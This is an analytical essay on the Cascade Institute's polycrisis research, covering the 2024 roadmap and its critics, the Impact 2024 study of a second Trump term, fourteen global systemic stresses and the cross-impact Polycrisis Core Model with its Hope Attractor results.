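In *Positive Pathways*, Lawrence and Shipman describe a progression of three ways of thinking about such change. Leverage points are places where a small action has a large effect. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a change drives itself, and reformers may fear them but can also use them. Stability landscapes covering several systems extend the ball-and-basin model to combinations of systems, such as an energy system and a political order that support each other. They recommend newer tools, including cross-impact balance analysis, for finding combinations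 that are stable and desirable.

Crises can create openings for change, but the change may be for better or worse. Lawrence and his co-authors warn in the guide that a system displaced by a crisis may settle into a worse state despite everyone's best efforts. Nationalist leaders can also use a crisis, as they do in the January paper's main feedback loop.

### The Potsdam conference and the Roadmap

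On 27 and 28 May 2024, the Cascade Institute led a workshop in Potsdam on the obstacles facing polycrisis research. Cascade convened it with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and two Potsdam institutes, one for climate impact research and one for sustainability. Royal Roads University lists participants from Kenya, South Africa, Brazil, India and China, as well as from Europe and North America.

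The discussions fed into the *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap*, which Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues (2024) published in August. In their summary, the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Roadmap Identifies Gaps, Opportunities, and Priorities for Polycrisis Research and Action* (2024), they write that the term still has no authoritative definition but that its supporters broadly agree on five features: interacting crises cause harms that they would not cause separately, have no single root cause, produce deep uncertainty, arise within complex systems, and require new kinds of research and action.

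Unlike the others, the last of these describes a need for the field rather than a property of crises. Someone who accepts that crises interact but thinks existing institutions can cope would reject part of the Roadmap's account of polycrisis.

They set out gaps and priorities in four areas:

| Area | Gap | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Researchers disagree about crisis versus risk, about power, and about how much interaction makes a polycrisis | State positions openly, since some disputes may have no resolution |
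| Evidence | Studies often leave the systems, their boundaries and the crises unclear | Identify how crises pass between systems, and learn from past cases |
| Practice | A "negativity problem" limits the audience, and policymakers have little part in the research | Bring in communications experts and sympathetic policymakers |
| Community | The field lacks a cohesive identity, posts and regular meetings | Include more people from the Global South and fund members |

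The second row matters most for Lawrence's own framework. His January questions about boundaries and normal behaviour were still open in August, and according to the April guide, analysts also have no workable indicators of whether a global system is in equilibrium.

Cascade also runs Polycrisis.org, a website launched in September 2023 with a resource library, an introductory course, an events list and a map of people and organisations in the field.

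### Do crises reinforce one another?

The special issue's other articles were due to start appearing in October 2024. In May 2025, Cambridge University Press still described the theory and its applications as "nascent and contested" in a webinar notice titled *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*.

The economist Noah Smith had raised the most direct objection in 2022, arguing that writers on polycrisis exaggerate how connected the world's problems are, and that the world economy has buffers that soften shocks and help solve several problems at once. Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) review such criticism in *Understanding polycrisis*, including the idea of "polysolutions", responses to one crisis that also ease others. An energy shock, for instance, might push governments towards renewable power and so help with climate change. On this view, crises often prompt innovation and cooperation, and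 nobody should assume that they reinforce one another.

Mark and colleagues still defend the concept. They argue that cooperation depends on trust in institutions and science, and that this trust has been eroding for years in many societies. They cite the spread of misinformation during COVID-19. Their argument gives a reason to expect less cooperation now than in the past, but it doesn't show that the buffers have failed.

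Lawrence's reply is weaker. In the commentary, he responds to Smith and Ferguson by asking which other concepts would capture the present better and what they would overlook. That is a fair question, but it doesn't address Smith's claim about buffers. In the guide, he and his co-authors accept that one crisis "may on occasion dampen another" and say that the real danger comes from crises that keep worsening each other. That danger is a good reason to study reinforcing loops first, but it isn't evidence that they are more common or stronger. *Positive Pathways* comes closer to the objection by treating crises as opportunities, but it concerns changes that people might make deliberately, whereas Smith argues that markets and governments already make many such adjustments. Lawrence has not established how often crises dampen one another, and his diagrams can't help because they leave those cases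 out.

### When does a crisis begin?

Mark and colleagues also disagree with Cascade about what a crisis is. They define it as a period of high and generally rising risk in which people must make urgent decisions to avoid severe outcomes. The Cuban missile crisis therefore counts as a crisis, but not under the January paper's definition, which requires actual harm.

They calculate risk by multiplying a causal factor by the system's vulnerability and exposure to it. A bridge may be too weak to survive a tornado, for example, but the risk is low if it stands where tornadoes are rare. They prefer a definition based on risk because it draws attention to the time when decisions can still prevent a disaster. But somebody then has to judge the risk before any harm occurs, which makes it easier for politicians to declare a crisis for their own purposes, and Lawrence's group wanted to avoid that.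 The disagreement is also partly verbal, since Lawrence calls the dangerous period before the harm "systemic risk".

The complaint about equilibrium is more serious. Mark and colleagues doubt that the idea suits societies, economies and ecosystems, which never stop changing. The guide partly answers this by using "dynamic equilibrium" to mean a range of normal behaviour, and the ball in its basin is always moving. But without indicators for the edges of that range, nobody can say whether world politics has left it or is changing in the usual way. Lawrence lists this as future work.

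The two definitions also lead to different expectations about whether a polycrisis will end. Because much of the damage to the planet is irreversible, Mark and colleagues describe a "now-permanent state of polycrisis". In Lawrence's model, a crisis ends when the system settles, even if the resulting state is terrible. A permanent polycrisis would require systems that never settle, which he has not argued for.

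### Uncertainty and power

Some scholars think the word "polycrisis" both describes events and expresses how hard the present is to understand. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space*, an article written for the special issue in response to the January paper, presents polycrisis as a struggle with the uncertainties of the Anthropocene. It treats uncertainty as a matter of political judgement as well as scientific method, and recommends techniques for making decisions under deep uncertainty. These techniques are generally used to find policies that would work tolerably well across many possible futures, rather than the best policy for one forecast.

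In 2022 Lawrence found a similar view unsatisfying and wanted the concept to reduce uncertainty. He has since moved some way towards that view. The Roadmap includes deep uncertainty among the five features and says that interactions between crises strain comprehension. But his guides still treat better maps as the main remedy. They give little help to a minister who has to act before anyone can establish which arrows on the map are right.

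The objection about power is older, and Lawrence takes it more seriously in 2024 than he did in 2022. Güney Işikara argues that talk of complexity hides the real cause, capitalism. Lawrence replies that this may treat capitalism as too uniform and oversimplify the causes, but he concedes that poor systems thinking can hide who benefits from a crisis. He argues that good systems thinking explains power better. In his account, powerful actors shape the rules to suit themselves, and the resulting systems grow beyond their control and help determine who becomes powerful.

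This argument is promising and resembles his doctoral thesis on how violence and world order shape each other, but he has not fully developed it. By his own account, the January paper "merely hints" at the politics of global crises. The April guide did little to change this, because the boxes in its diagrams represent occurrences such as inflation or famine, so a bank or an oil company appears only through its effects. Albert addresses this gap in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis* by asking what futures are open to movements that oppose the dominant order. He cites Lawrence and Shipman for a similar idea of equilibria that people could steer towards, but they have yet to answer his question about which political coalitions could get there.

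### Polycrisis and systemic risk

Liu and Renn's review, *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, finds that both concepts depend on dense connections through which one disruption can spread, and that both assume analysts can tell where one system ends and another begins. The review also lists three differences, which closely follow Lawrence's: the timing of the harm, the number of systems and the place of complexity. The agreement is weak confirmation of his distinctions, because Renn co-wrote the January paper and the review cites Lawrence's work for them.

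Liu and Renn also include "coincidences that are not causally related" in a polycrisis, provided that their impacts interact. A case from Mark and colleagues suggests how this can fit with Lawrence's insistence on causal entanglement, although the two seem to conflict. Locust swarms and COVID-19 struck East Africa at the same time but had separate origins. The pandemic then disrupted pesticide supplies, which made the swarms harder to control. The crises thus became entangled through their effects, which is enough for Lawrence's definition. But the case was regional, and his definition concerns global systems.

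Lawrence's 2024 texts also contain a simpler way to relate systemic risk and polycrisis than a list of differences. In the commentary, stresses create systemic risks, and triggers turn those risks into cascading failures. Systemic risk is then the condition of a stressed system before it fails, and a polycrisis can follow when several such systems fail and affect one another. On that account, researchers in the two fields study different stages of the same process, and the systemic risk measures economists and engineers already use could help supply the indicators Lawrence lacks.

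## Assessing a second Trump term, long-term stresses and the world in 2040, late 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, a month before the American presidential election, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon, Kemp and Shipman used the polycrisis framework in *Impact 2024* to examine what a second Trump presidency might do to global systems already under strain (Homer-Dixon, Kemp and colleagues, 2024). Luke Kemp is a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he studies the history and future of extreme global risk. The Global Risk Institute, which serves the financial sector, paid for the study.

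According to Royal Roads University's *Cascade Institute report on inter-systemic impacts if Trump reelected*, Homer-Dixon and colleagues first treated the election as a critical juncture, a moment that could send events down one of several lasting paths, and traced the direct and second-order effects of Trump's main proposals. They then mapped the feedbacks that might connect those effects. They drew on published commentary and confidential interviews with experts, some of whom identified as conservative. They acknowledge that their own values influenced the analysis.

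They expected four main chains of effects:

- American tariffs provoke Chinese retaliation, which raises inflation and slows growth.
- Trump expands his power over institutions such as the military and the Department of Justice, which emboldens authoritarian leaders elsewhere.
- Mass deportations cause labour shortages and then an economic downturn.
- The United States leaves bodies such as the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Others follow, and the world becomes less able to handle pandemics, conflict and climate change.

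They also expected a smaller American security presence abroad, which might start regional arms races, and more uncertainty about how Washington would respond to a crisis. Their worst case was a war between great powers, but they thought this was far from inevitable and would depend on how other countries reacted.

The authors did not study Kamala Harris in the same way. The Cascade Institute's *Impact 2024* FAQ explains that her campaign mostly promised to stabilise existing systems, while Trump's proposed to disrupt them. That is a fair reason to focus on Trump, but the authors also concluded that a trade war and weaker institutions were much more likely under him than under Harris, even though they had examined only Trump in depth.

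### Vicious cycles and later events

After Trump won, Shipman and Lawrence summarised the research for readers of the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail in *Can we prevent Trump 2.0 from spiralling into catastrophe?* They mentioned eight vicious cycles and described three: the trade war, the exodus from institutions, and a loop that starts with deportations. Deportations damage farming and construction, the economic damage inflames hostility to foreigners, and that hostility makes harsher measures against immigrants seem legitimate.

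They base their advice to Canada on these loops. If the deportation cycle takes hold, irregular migration across the border will be a lasting problem, so Canada needs both border restrictions and a long-term programme to settle people around the country. If the United States leaves international bodies, Canada should stay and urge its allies to stay, because each departure makes membership less valuable to the remaining members.

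On 2 April 2025 Trump announced the most sweeping American tariff increase since 1930, according to *The Global Economic Effects of Trump 2025 Tariffs* (2025). Tariffs set country by country covered 86 per cent of US imports, and tariffs on most other imports rose by 10 percentage points. Even South Korea, a free-trade partner, faced an increase of 25 points. The CFA Institute Research Foundation (2025) found that uncertainty about US economic policy reached its highest level ever at the start of Trump's second term.

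Trump had campaigned on tariffs, though, so predicting them did not require systems analysis. The harder forecast was that retaliation would escalate and slow growth worldwide. *The 2025 Trade War* (Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vasquez, 2025) estimates the costs with an economic model. About half of US states lose income in it, some by more than 3 per cent, and Canada, Mexico, China and Ireland are among the countries with the largest losses. These estimates support the reasoning in *Impact 2024*, but they do not measure what happened.

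The expectation about security looks weaker. By August 2026 the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* page listed articles by Lawrence's colleagues about American strikes on Iran and Venezuela and the effects of the Iran war. The strikes don't fit a simple retreat, but the forecast may yet turn out partly right, because a government can attack Iran and still protect its allies less.

Shipman and Lawrence predicted that an American withdrawal might lead other members to leave or lose interest. A withdrawal alone would not confirm this exodus, because only the other members' behaviour can show whether the loop exists.

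### Fourteen global stresses

In the Globe article, Shipman and Lawrence wrote that Trump was in many ways a product of stresses that predated him, such as inequality and weakening institutions. Lawrence's next major report, *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025), was about stresses of this kind. He wrote it with Shipman and Chris Collins, another fellow in Cascade's polycrisis program, for the Global Risk Institute and its audience of investors and risk analysts.

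A global stress must span several continents or affect most of humanity. The authors looked for candidates in 17 main risk reports from insurers, governments, international bodies and others. They chose reports that were global in scope, covered several systems, and were no more than four years old and at least ten pages long. They then selected the issues that met their definition and seemed most threatening.

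| Area | Stresses |
|---|---|
| Environment and health | Climate heating; ecological degradation; toxicity (long-lasting chemicals and microplastics); zoonotic disease transfer (new diseases passing from animals to people) |
| Population and supply | Demographic divergence (ageing rich countries and young poor ones); industrial food production; changing energy supply |
| Economy | Financial interconnectedness; economic headwinds; economic inequality |
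| Politics and technology | Ideological fragmentation and polarization; political-institutional decay; geopolitical transition; propagation of artificial intelligence |

Lawrence had criticised risk lists for following the news, yet the selection draws on 17 reports that are mostly risk lists. A slow pressure that their compilers overlooked would be unlikely to make the fourteen. The paper also gives no scores for the candidates, so a reader cannot tell how close the next candidate came to being included.

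Industrial food production is an example of a stress that affects several systems. Rice, maize and wheat provide 60 per cent of the calories people eat, so disease or prolonged bad weather affecting these crops could hurt much of the world at once. Countries specialise in what they grow most efficiently and import the rest, which leaves about 85 per cent of them with low or marginal self-sufficiency in food. Much of this trade passes through a few routes that are hard to replace. Food production also generates 30 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and rising food prices can contribute to political unrest.

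Lawrence and his co-authors accept that trade can also make the food system more resilient, since a country whose harvest fails can buy from one with a good harvest. The system's fragility depends on whether trade would continue if harvests failed in several large producers in the same year, so the 85 per cent figure does not by itself show that the system is fragile.

"Economic headwinds" covers several pressures on growth, including the trade war. Governments increasingly use trade, currencies and supply chains as weapons, which raises costs. Debt makes adjustment harder. Public debt worldwide is about $100 trillion and is on course to equal a year of global output by the end of the decade. More than three billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on education or health. Supply chains are also vulnerable to drought, which has limited traffic through the Panama Canal,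 and to Houthi attacks, which have driven ships away from the Red Sea. The resulting hardship can strengthen the loop between economic turmoil and nationalism that the 2024 paper describes.

The authors define a stress as something that develops over time, so the most useful figures are trends. They give one for climate heating, which sped up from 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010 to 0.27°C since then. Their food figures each cover a single point in time and could describe a system that is getting safer. Income inequality among all the world's people has fallen since 1988 to about its lowest level in a century, while inequality within countries has risen for two-thirds of humanity. Whether this stress is getting worse depends on which measure a reader thinks matters for political stability.

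Lawrence and colleagues name data sources for every stress and call the report a starting point for monitoring. They count how many of nine global systems each stress affects, but warn that this measures breadth, not severity. Twelve of the 14 stresses affect the economy, more than any other system.

### Artificial intelligence

Lawrence appears to have written little about artificial intelligence (AI) beyond the last entry in the list of stresses. The institute's other papers on AI include one by Collins on risks to Canadian banks and insurers and one by Edward Parson on whether AI could run an economy.

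Lawrence, Shipman and Collins trace the stress to infrastructure. Organisations are quickly adopting AI, with little regulation, to run services such as health care and energy, although its workings are opaque and it is becoming more autonomous. They think this creates new ways for essential services to fail and makes cyberattacks more dangerous. They also consider the risk to humanity's existence "non-negligible", whether from a sudden catastrophe or accumulating harms.

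They then follow the effects into five other systems. In world politics, competition between great powers discourages caution, and AI lets criminals and terrorists cause disruption on a global scale. In domestic politics, AI makes misinformation more convincing and helps governments watch their citizens. Data centres' energy demand may rise by 160 per cent by 2030, and their need for cooling water could leave less for farms.

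The report gives two quite different figures on jobs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. The International Labour Organization estimates that only one person in four works in an occupation now exposed to displacement. The figures are compatible because the first is about future abilities and the second is about present jobs. The survey was already two years old when the report appeared, a long time in this field, and the 13-year shift is a reason not to rely on any single date.

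The section clearly shows how many systems AI affects. It is less informative about which links are strongest, and it mentions possible benefits without weighing them against the harms.

### How the Polycrisis Core Model works

Lawrence and his colleagues turned to cross-impact balance analysis to study which future conditions could exist together, which a list of stresses does not show. The German scholar Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle pioneered the method in the early 2000s, and Royal Roads University reported in 2024 that the team was exploring it. By August 2025, they had used it to build an early version of a model of the whole world, which Homer-Dixon (2025) described that month in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 summary*.

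Homer-Dixon leads the project, Lawrence the work on the model's structure, and Shipman the analysis. Collins, Kemp and Janzwood contributed judgements, as did Simone Philpot, a Cascade fellow who specialises in conflict modelling and decision analysis.

Earlier world models, such as the one behind *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, use equations that need measured quantities. Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, argues that this favours physical processes and neglects politics, where experts can often say only that one thing makes another more likely. Verbal scenarios and causal loop diagrams can include politics but, according to the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), cannot properly combine influences of different strengths. The new method partly repairs two weaknesses of Lawrence's diagrams by giving each link a number,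 which can be negative.

The model has eleven systems, each with three to five possible states. World order, for example, ranges from fragmentation to "thick global governance". A scenario combines one state from each system, which allows 4,050,000 scenarios. The team scored how each state influences every state of the other systems, from −3 (strongly inhibiting) to +3 (strongly promoting). For instance, they scored the influence of widespread state failure on the fragmentation of world order as +3.

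A made-up case with two systems shows the arithmetic. Suppose that warming can be low or high and that government can be cooperative or fragmented. Each row shows the influence of one state on the other system:

| Influence of | on cooperative government | on fragmented government | on low warming | on high warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low warming | +1 | −1 | | |
| High warming | −2 | +2 | | |
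| Cooperative government | | | +2 | −2 |
| Fragmented government | | | −2 | +2 |

Low warming and cooperative government are a consistent combination because each favours the other. Low warming has a score of +1 for its effect on cooperation and −1 for its effect on fragmentation, while cooperative government has a score of +2 for its effect on low warming and −2 for its effect on high warming. High warming and fragmented government are also consistent, since each has a score of +2 for its effect on the other.

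The two mixed combinations fail because each system undermines the other's present state. When warming is low and government is fragmented, low warming favours cooperation and fragmented government favours high warming. When warming is high and government is cooperative, high warming favours fragmentation and cooperative government favours low warming.

The method then follows an unstable combination until it reaches a stable one, which the team calls an attractor, like the bottom of the basin in the 2024 paper. This requires a rule about what changes first. The core model changes one system at a time, starting with the one that fits least well with the others, and rules out some jumps between states.

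If the toy world starts with low warming and fragmented government, high warming scores +2 and low warming −2, a gap of 4. The gap for government is only 2, because cooperation scores +1 and fragmentation −1. Warming therefore changes first, and the toy world ends up with high warming and fragmentation. If the rule changed both systems at once, the toy world would keep switching between high warming with cooperation and low warming with fragmentation.

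A single judgement can affect the outcome as much as the rule does. If an expert thought low warming favoured cooperation more strongly, and scored the effect at +3 and −3, government would be inconsistent by 6 and would change first. The same starting point would then lead to low warming and cooperation.

### Results, and how much they depend on the scores

Version 3.0, from April 2026, has 11 stable scenarios. Homer-Dixon describes three in detail:

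| Stable scenario | Starting scenarios that lead to it | Share of all scenarios | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | 1,674,576 | 41% | Illiberal democracies, rival blocs, civil and proxy wars, low growth |
| Mad Max | 688,451 | 17% | Failed states, widespread violence, economic collapse, failed food production |
| Hope Attractor | 51,733 | 1.3% | Strong democracies, rules-based cooperation, low violence, clean energy, low inequality |

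All three futures, including the best, involve warming of 2.5 to 4°C by 2100. In this model, the best future differs from the worst in its politics, technology and economy. At a webinar described in *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), Homer-Dixon said there appeared to be no way to reach the good outcome without democracy.

By August 2026 the team had revised the results. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) reports ten attractors. About 67,000 scenarios now lead to the hopeful one and 1.8 million to one called "Deterioration". The present world is among the 1.8 million, so in the model it moves to Deterioration unless people intervene.

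The shares in the table are not probabilities, because they give every starting scenario equal weight, however far-fetched, and would change if the team divided a system into more states. The hopeful basin contained about 100,000 scenarios in November 2025, 52,000 in April and 67,000 in August. It has stayed small throughout, which is a more reliable finding than any of the exact numbers.

The scores are a bigger problem. They record the team's confidence that an influence exists, but the method adds them up as if they measured its size. A slight effect that the team is sure of can therefore outweigh a large but uncertain one. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team did not know. Homer-Dixon cites 1,832 causal judgements, but that figure counts every cell in the matrix, including the zeros.

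The team does have some safeguards. Scores for the effect of one state on another system must add up to zero, so anyone who rates one outcome as more likely must rate others as less likely. The judgements rest on about 200 pages of research and reasoning, which Homer-Dixon has promised to release along with the matrix so that others can try their own scores. At the webinar, he called the model "somewhat crude" and said the team was preparing the work for *Nature*.

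The team tried one such comparison using Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. They taught Claude the model's structure and mathematics and had it produce its own scores. Of these, 40 per cent matched the team's and 86 per cent were within one point. Claude's scores gave six attractors, five of them bad and one nearly identical to the Hope Attractor.

The hopeful result survived many changes to the scores, which is encouraging. The exercise is less convincing as an independent check, because Claude had learned the team's systems and categories and had presumably read much of the same research. Being within one point is also a fairly loose standard on a seven-point scale. A panel of outside experts who disagreed with the team about politics would be a harder test.

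Homer-Dixon calls the Hope Attractor "neither speculative nor aspirational", which claims more than the method can support. The calculation shows that the hopeful conditions support one another according to the team's judgements, which could be wrong in the same direction. The route there is also less certain than it looks from the April results, in which the nearest scenario leading to hope was only four steps from the present. Moving from low growth to guided growth and bringing warming below 2.5°C each count as one step, although one could be far harder than the other.

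Lawrence was still a fellow at the Cascade Institute in August 2026, working from Waterloo, Ontario.
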